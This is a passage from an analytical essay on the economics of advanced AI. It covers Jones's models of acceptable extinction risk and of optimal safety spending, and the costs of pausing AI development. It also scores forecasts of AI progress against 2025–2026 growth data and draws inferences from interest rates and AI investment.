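Part of the result also comes from counting additional people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. To test how much this matters, the blog post assumes that AI makes incomes infinite and raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent. The acceptable risk is then 52 per cent if every additional person counts fully, but 8 per cent if each additional person counts for less than the one before.

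Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Each person faces the same danger in both cases, but many people think extinction is much worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason for the distinction: people who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but that is no protection against extinction.

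### When the growth itself is uncertain

Jones's break-even risks assume that the boom is certain if people survive. If a guaranteed boom justifies a risk of up to one third, it must make the future 1.5 times as valuable as the baseline, because two thirds of 1.5 is 1. If the boom has only a 25 per cent chance of happening, the expected value of survival is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.5, or 1.125 times the baseline. The acceptable risk then falls to 1 − 1/1.125, or about 11 per cent.

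The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities and for a more cautious starting point of 2 per cent, roughly Jones's result for a gamma of 3.

| Chance of lasting fast growth | Acceptable risk, if certain growth justifies one third | Acceptable risk, if certain growth justifies 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 2% |
| 25% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 2.75% | 1.4% | 0.06% |

This calculation is only an illustration, because it uses the tournament's probabilities for a boom that lasts forever in Jones's model, while the tournament's question covered one year of growth. A single year at 15 per cent, followed by a return to 2 per cent, is worth far less. In Jones's model with log utility, it would justify a risk of about 1.7 per cent if it were certain, and about 0.4 per cent if it had a 25 per cent chance.

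The calculation also assumes that the danger is the same whether or not the boom happens. Jones thinks the two probably go together, since an AI powerful enough to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to escape control. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the AI is that powerful, and the danger exists only if it is. People should then accept a risk of up to one-third in that case and none otherwise, or about 8 per cent overall. This is lower than 11 per cent because the catastrophe would strike only when people had the most to lose. The original one-third limit would still apply to a developer who could find out before deployment that its AI was the powerful kind, so the uncertainty lowers the acceptable risk only for people who have to decide without knowing.

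Slow growth has a similar effect. Agrawal and colleagues note that in Jones's later work with Tonetti, AI raises output only 4 per cent above its normal path after 20 years and 19 per cent after 40. If output then stayed 19 per cent above that path, log utility would justify a risk of 1 to 2 per cent.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), Jones takes the risk as given, assumes that AI development will go ahead, and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer.

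US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year if the money removed the whole risk. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

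Jones then builds a model in which money can remove only part of the risk. In the main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending in this case is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, even if future generations are not counted. If people also care about one future generation as large as today's population, the figure rises to 29.5 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averages 8.1 per cent across them, but in a third of them it is zero, because the risk is very small or the spending reduces it too little.

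The figure of 15.8 per cent in the March 2025 draft appears to be a mistake. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The equations seem to compare the benefit with one year's cost instead of ten years'. With the full cost included, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, because spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and achieve a reduction in risk worth $25,000.

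This doesn't show that safety spending is a bad investment. We can only guess how much risk the money would remove, and the first few billion dollars would probably do far more good per dollar than the last few trillion. In *A.I. & Economic Growth* (2025), a talk to business executives, Jones argues for a smaller sum of $100 billion, about 0.3 per cent of US GDP. That is roughly $300 per American, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by just 0.003 percentage points.

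Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general, including nuclear wars and pandemics. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on prevention, even if it ignores people who are not yet born.

### What a delay would cost

Another way to reduce the risk is to wait while researchers make AI safer. Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, argued against this in June 2026 after reading Clancy's estimate that one year of slightly faster growth is worth over a trillion dollars. If so small a gain is worth that much, pausing AI could forfeit an enormous amount. Krier adds that more people would stay in poverty and some would die waiting for medical advances. He accepts that a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but thinks "the evidentiary bar for delaying technological development should obviously be pretty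 high".

A delay mostly postpones these gains, though, so an analyst who counts the boom's whole value as the cost of a pause is estimating the cost of a permanent ban. If Jones's boom starts a year late and then proceeds as before, people are about 7 per cent poorer at every later date than they would have been. Under log utility, this lowers the value of the future by about 0.7 per cent, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. With gamma at 2, a reduction of 0.2 points is enough. If AI would also halve mortality, these thresholds rise to about 1.1 points under log utility and 0.7 points with gamma at 2. A one-year pause that cut the risk from 5 per cent to 3 per cent would easily exceed all of these thresholds, while one that did nothing for safety would be a net loss.

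Houlden's calculations are less favourable to a six-month pause because he assumes it achieves less. He assumes that AI brings 30 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and that the pause cuts this risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. In most of the cases he tries, the pause does more harm than good. It helps only when gamma is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The gain is then as much as 3.3 per cent of the value of the future, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4 per cent.

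The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a stronger case against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) by counting only people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and those who die during a delay would never benefit from the technology. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would extend this to 1,400 years by ending ageing. On these assumptions, launching it raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). Even if it added only 20 years, launching it would raise life expectancy if that chance were below one third.

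These limits compare launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research, the best delay is often a few months or years. He expects the most useful research to happen just after developers build a superintelligence but before they release it, because they can then study the real system. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause briefly. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban.

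Counting future people can change the answer completely. Bostrom notes his earlier finding that even very long delays can be justified on this basis if they make extinction less likely. If humanity would eventually reach the same population and living standards anyway, a delay does future generations little harm compared with extinction, which would prevent them from existing. In Jones's model, if AI only raises incomes, the acceptable risk also falls towards zero as the discount rate does. But if AI also halves mortality, a very low discount rate pushes the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because the benefits of longer lives and a larger population are then barely discounted, even in the far future. That result compares AI now with no AI ever, so it would not justify a 90 per cent risk today if people could get the same medicine more safely by waiting.

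The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's approach in *Full speed ahead!*, partly because it leaves out future generations. He also doubts that it reflects what living people want. He suspects most would refuse even a small risk of being killed by AI in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replied that he considers the focus on existing people one part of a reasonable view, not the whole truth.

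The acceptable risk also depends on who would receive the gains. Jones assumes that everyone's consumption grows by 10 per cent a year. The 2026 review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* cites work by Trammell and Korinek in which output grows rapidly while workers' share of it collapses, even if wages rise. If only a quarter of people enjoyed the fast growth and everyone else's income rose at the usual 2 per cent, the arithmetic would be the same as for a 25 per cent chance of a boom, and the acceptable risk under log utility would fall from one third to 11 per cent. The other three quarters would face the same danger for no extra income, so on income alone they should accept no risk. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, but for the poor this depends on the new wealth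 and medicine reaching them.

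## How well such forecasts have held up

Nobody can score the tournament's growth forecasts before 2100 unless a boom comes first, but researchers can already score other forecasts by the same people and more recent forecasts about AI. By late 2026, most forecasters had badly underestimated what AI would be able to do, but those who expected ordinary economic growth had been right so far.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

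The Forecasting Research Institute has compared the tournament's forecasts with results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
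| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they also thought each of these results was unlikely. Faster progress in language models would raise all four outcomes together, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

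Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI and less accurate for green technology.

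Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public but did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about 1 standard deviation, though even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. For world growth, both rules give about 3 per cent a year. The institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and that neither rule could predict a break with the past.

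More recent forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts, including those he made as a member of the LEAP panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
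| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow.

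According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. Todd attributes his own early misses partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, which often led him to forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. His review is informal, he has a stake in the result, and the period it covers happened to be one of fast progress. But the errors are in the same direction as the tournament's, and choosing different tests would not eliminate gaps this large.

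### Growth in 2025 and 2026

Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right about this. The table compares some of the forecasts with official figures.

| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| World growth, 2025 | 3.5% | About 3% a year since 1900 |
| World growth, 2026 and 2027 (IMF forecast) | 3.1% and 3.4% | 15% in the tournament question |
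| US growth, 2026 and 2027 (IMF forecast) | 2.3% in both years | 2.5% a year for 2025–29 (economists' median) |
| US growth, third quarter of 2026, yearly rate | 4.3% | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| US output per hour, year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |

The world figures and the IMF's US forecasts come from the Associated Press report on the IMF's October outlook. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected US growth to average 3.3 per cent a year from 2025 to 2029 if AI progressed rapidly. If growth averaged 2.3 per cent from 2025 to 2027, it would have to reach about 4.8 per cent in both 2028 and 2029 to match that forecast.

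The quarterly figure of 4.3 per cent, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Output rose by only about 1.1 per cent in the three months. These annualised rates also vary a lot from quarter to quarter. The rate was only 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, and Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, gives a running estimate of 2.9 per cent for the last quarter of 2026.

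Investment in AI is already adding to these figures, because building a data centre counts as output even if it never earns a profit. The BEA first reported third-quarter growth of 3.4 per cent, then revised it to 4.3 per cent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment, driven by AI construction and software. But much of the equipment comes from abroad, and the BEA subtracts imports from GDP. This is one reason GDP grew at a rate of 4.3 per cent while consumer spending and private investment together grew at 5.8 per cent.

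The contribution from using AI is harder to see, but Acemoglu's formula gives a rough estimate. With labour's share of income at 60 per cent, AI helping with 5.7 per cent of tasks, and his figure of a 27 per cent saving on each, productivity would be 0.9 per cent higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues put the share of work that AI does in mid-2026 at only 1.4 per cent, which lowers the estimate to 0.2 per cent. Most of the gain has built up since late 2022, so using AI has added between less than 0.1 and about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

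An effect of that size is about as large as the errors in the statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour had risen by 2.1 per cent over the year, then raised the figure to 2.4 per cent a few weeks later in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since the end of 2019, a period that began before ChatGPT was released, productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year. That is faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but close to the average since 1947.

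Some of the detailed figures look more like an early effect of AI. In non-financial corporations, output per hour rose by 5 per cent over the year. Workers' share of output in the wider business sector fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Both changes would follow if firms were replacing labour with machines. But profits per unit of output in non-financial corporations also rose by almost 19 per cent, and higher prices or strong demand could explain some of that increase. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly.

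The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) includes a scenario in which investment in AI pays off better than expected. In that scenario, world GDP is 0.6 per cent above the IMF's main forecast by 2029, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). One year of 15 per cent growth would leave world GDP about 12 per cent above the main forecast, twenty times the gain in the IMF's scenario. The newspaper also reports the IMF's view that AI clearly speeds up particular kinds of work but has had a limited effect on the figures for whole economies.

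The data for 2026 are compatible with two different forecasts of faster growth later on. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, but only after most businesses had adopted it. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) notes that Goldman Sachs assumed productivity booms usually start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses use the technology. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group that analyses US economic policy, expects AI's contribution to peak at 0.2 points in 2032.

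### Whether being wrong about AI means being wrong about growth

The superforecasters underestimated AI, but this is only weak evidence that they also underestimated growth, because they already gave very capable AI a 75 per cent chance by 2100. If they had been certain of it and had kept their doubts about its economic effects, their growth forecast would have risen only from 2.75 to 3.7 per cent.

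The economists in the 2026 survey are in a similar position. If one of them became certain of the rapid scenario but changed no other views, their forecast for US growth in the late 2040s would rise from 2.5 per cent to 3.5 per cent.

The error about AI could matter more in two ways. First, if AI arrives decades earlier than people expected, the economy has more time before 2100 to build the robots, power stations and companies that growth requires. Objections to a boom within ten years of very capable AI are less convincing when applied to seventy years. Second, forecasters may have doubted the growth because they pictured a weaker kind of AI. Superforecasters who took "artificial general intelligence" to mean a good office assistant should raise their growth estimates after seeing AI solve famous problems in mathematics.

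The past two years are some evidence that AI's abilities and economic growth are only loosely connected. AI's test scores, revenue and use at work all exceeded what most people forecast, but economic growth didn't. AI revenue of $100 billion a year is only about 0.3 per cent of US GDP, so even a large error in forecasting it hardly changes a growth forecast. If revenue kept doubling every year, though, it would reach about 10 per cent of today's GDP in five years, and an error of the same percentage would be easy to see in the national figures.

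Ordinary growth since 2022 is very weak evidence of which tournament group was right. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 25 per cent chance of a boom works out to about 0.37 per cent a year, and the superforecasters' 2.75 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. The experts' forecast therefore implied a 98.5 per cent chance of four years without a boom, and the superforecasters' implied 99.9 per cent. Someone who initially put the odds that the superforecasters were right at three to one should now put them at about 3.04 to one. If growth stays ordinary until 2050, those odds will rise to only 3.3 to one.

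### Choosing between superforecasters and experts

In 2024, before the institute had scored any of the questions, Clancy put odds of three to one on the superforecasters for the danger from engineered pathogens. Applied to growth, the same odds would give an average forecast of 8.3 per cent (three-quarters of 2.75 plus a quarter of 25), while even odds would give 13.9 per cent. Clancy gives three reasons for the three-to-one odds.

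The people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent and the worst fifth at 7 per cent. Among experts the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. Clancy takes skill at predicting others' answers as a sign of understanding their arguments. But the superforecasters, who were better at this overall, did worse than the experts on AI, giving the observed results less than half as much probability. They came closer than the experts on hydrogen and carbon capture. This comparison covers only two groups and a few questions, and it doesn't rule out that the skill helps elsewhere. But accuracy on the 38 scored questions also had no clear connection with views on long-term risk, so the results provide no new support for Clancy's argument.

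Clancy also points out that people who worry about AI tend to worry more about other catastrophes. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14 per cent chance that an asteroid, a supervolcano or some other natural disaster would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01 per cent among the least concerned third. AI has nothing to do with the risk of natural disasters, so at least one of these groups must have a general bias. Clancy thinks the pessimists are more likely to be biased, because gloomy people may choose to study catastrophes, while superforecasters who are too optimistic discover their bias when their forecasts fail.

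This argument works well for extinction but less well for growth, because a pessimist has no obvious reason to predict a boom. The scored questions suggest that the experts have a different bias, towards expecting technology to move fast, which would inflate a growth forecast. It led them to overestimate progress on hydrogen and carbon capture. The superforecasters seem to have the opposite bias about AI. Clancy says they get regular feedback, but in 2025 they again set their forecasts too low.

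Clancy acknowledges that his evidence on track records was thin. In one study of aid programmes, academics and superforecasters predicted the programmes' effects about equally well, but the superforecasters were better at judging how uncertain they should be. In another, biosecurity specialists and futurists gave probabilities for attacks with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Their low estimates add up to 1.23 attacks, their middle estimates to 2.75 and their high ones to 5.4, and one attack happened. Clancy takes this as a sign that experts overestimate such dangers, but if attacks are independent and the true expected number was 2.75, there was a 24 per cent chance of seeing one or none. Exactly one attack is only about twice as likely under the low estimates as under the middle ones.

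The tournament has since produced better evidence. If the four AI results count as one event, the experts gave it about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did (24.6 against 9.7 per cent), which would cut Clancy's odds in favour of the superforecasters from three to one to about 1.2 to one. Treating the results as independent would instead give odds of more than 20 to one in favour of the experts, but the smaller change is much more reasonable. It also applies mainly to forecasts about AI. The superforecasters did well enough on the other resolved questions to offset their worse results on AI, so there is little reason to change the odds for pathogens.

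The AI results test only the part of the growth forecast on which the two groups nearly agreed, and neither group has a record on how AI affects an economy. The results are therefore not enough to justify roughly even odds on which group is right about growth. If even odds are used anyway, with the 5 per cent that a larger group of AI experts gave later, the average is 3.9 per cent, and it hardly matters which group an analyst trusts.

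The next test comes in 2030, the first deadline for the question about Bostrom and artificial general intelligence. The experts considered a yes nine times as likely as the superforecasters did, so if the answer is yes, someone who had favored the superforecasters by three to one should then favor the experts by three to one.

### What interest rates imply

Investors lose money if they misjudge the future, so they have a reason to be careful that forecasters of 2100 don't. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that this makes real interest rates (rates after inflation) a useful test of whether transformative AI is close. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. Lenders would demand higher rates in both cases, so low long-term rates suggest that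 investors expect neither.

The Ramsey rule, which links interest rates to expected growth, shows how strong this test is. The figures in the table are based on log utility, no impatience and ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year.

| What investors believe | Real interest rate on a 20-year loan |
|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2 per cent | 2.0% |
| 2.75 per cent chance of lasting 15 per cent growth, starting now | 2.1% |
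| 25 per cent chance of the same | 3.3% |
| 50 per cent chance of the same | 5.1% |
| Certain 15 per cent growth | 15% |
| 25 per cent chance of a single year at 15 per cent | 2.15% |

A nearly certain boom that was about to start would have an obvious effect on interest rates. But the tournament question asked about a single year of fast growth, and a 25 per cent chance of one within the next twenty years would raise the rate on a 20-year loan by only 0.15 points. A fast year after that would not affect the rate at all. Interest rates can therefore be evidence against the most confident forecasts of an early boom, but they can't show whether the chance of a fast year by 2100 is 25 or 2.75 per cent.

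A rise in interest rates would also be ambiguous evidence of whether investors expect very fast growth. Long-term borrowing costs have gone up in the large rich economies, and the IMF links this to heavy public debt. Inflation is also high, and companies' borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up whether or not the data centres ever transform the economy.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided some of these problems by looking at US bond yields just after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release had persuaded investors that a boom was coming, long-term yields should have risen. They typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi interpret this as investors expecting slower growth than before, or thinking a boom or extinction less likely. But a release can also disappoint investors who expected something better. And because there were few releases to study,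 other news in the same weeks could have moved yields.

All evidence of this kind faces a more basic objection. An investor who foresees a boom can bet on higher interest rates, but the bet may take years to pay off, and the winnings arrive when everyone is rich and money matters less, while a bet on extinction never pays off. A few well-informed people may therefore not be enough to move the market, and prices may reflect the views of investors who have never considered the question.

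### What AI investment implies

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan estimate how productive AI equipment would have to be for companies' current investment plans, known up to 2027, to make sense. She explains in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026) that it would have to be about 2.7 times as productive as before, whereas a typical improvement is 5 per cent. The 2.7 figure applies only to AI equipment, which is a small but growing part of the economy.

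If nothing further happens, this investment adds about 5 per cent to US output by 2030, or a little over 1 percentage point a year. Wachter compares that with the computer boom of the 1990s. The model then allows a 50 per cent chance of a further jump of the same size in each of two years.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra output by the early 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | About 5% |
| One | 50% | About 20% |
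| Two | 25% | More than 50% |

Wachter calls the last case a singularity. An extra 50 per cent over six years is about 7 points a year, which, added to ordinary growth of 2.5 per cent, makes nearly 10 per cent. Growth could be faster in single years, but the average is well below 15 per cent and covers only the United States. Over thirty years, output in this case rises to seven times its starting level, an average of 6.7 per cent a year.

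The extreme case has a 25 per cent chance because it requires two jumps, each given a 50 per cent chance. This figure is unrelated to the experts' 25 per cent. Wachter chose even odds because nobody knows whether another jump will come, and 50 per cent expresses the greatest uncertainty. Her interviewer suggested 30 per cent, which would cut the chance of two jumps to 9 per cent. The investment data support only the first step of the estimate, and the large numbers come from the assumed odds.

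Even that first step assumes that companies are right about their prospects. Wachter accepts that they may be overbuilding, as telephone companies did with fibre-optic cable in the 1990s, although people eventually used the cable. A listener suggested that companies may be counting on a government rescue, in which case they would invest more than they expect to earn back. Rivalry could have the same effect, since a company may spend heavily to take customers from a competitor without adding much to total output. Wachter also agreed that the estimate is too low in one respect, because it leaves out benefits to firms that buy AI services. Her figures are best read as estimates of what the economy would gain if investors are right.

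### How views changed in late 2026

Several prominent forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, largely because of AI's results in mathematics and its growing role in AI research. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of very fast progress, and that revenue has grown faster than the scenario projected. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project now expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow its development. Its members give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

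The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had been more sceptical, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would probably match the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil remains more cautious. In a debate that Patel hosted, he gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. His central estimate for the automation of all work was 2040.

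These are forecasts of ability, and people disagree most about how ability would translate into growth. Someone who accepts Patel's date could still put the chance of a year of 15 per cent growth by 2100 at 4 per cent if they share the superforecasters' implied view of the economics, or at 29 per cent if they share the AI experts' view. Erdil distinguishes between the two kinds of forecast. In a comment that Cunningham quotes, he wrote of the 30 per cent growth in Epoch AI's model that "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer".

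### The effect on a cost-benefit estimate

Such a change of mind can have a large effect in Clancy's model. If an analyst now sees even odds of a regime exit within ten years, the yearly chance is 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or 6.7 per cent. Only about 14 future years then count, compared with 49 at Clancy's yearly chance of 2 per cent.

The effect is much larger for science, because the average person benefits only after 74 years. The chance of lasting that long without an exit is 0.6 per cent, which leaves the equivalent of one month of benefits. The return from income falls from 38 to about 0.3, so a dollar spent on science would do less good through higher incomes than a dollar given to someone earning $50,000. Policies that work quickly lose much less. In Clancy's 2026 example of a single year of slightly faster US growth, the income gains would fall from $765 billion to about $350 billion.

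These figures count the arrival of very capable AI as an exit. If an analyst instead counted only 15 per cent growth as an exit, and agreed with the superforecasters that such AI has a 4 per cent chance of causing it, a 50 per cent chance of such AI within ten years would imply a 2 per cent chance of an exit. That is 0.2 per cent a year, and almost 500 future years would count.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance matters just as much. People who expect AI to transform the world within ten years often think that if it doesn't, something must be blocking it, and ordinary trends could then last a long time. On that view, there is a 50 per cent chance that today's science still brings its usual benefits, subject only to the other risks that Clancy lists, which come to about 0.4 per cent a year. The return from income is then around 340 instead of 0.3, although the forecast for the next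 ten years is the same.
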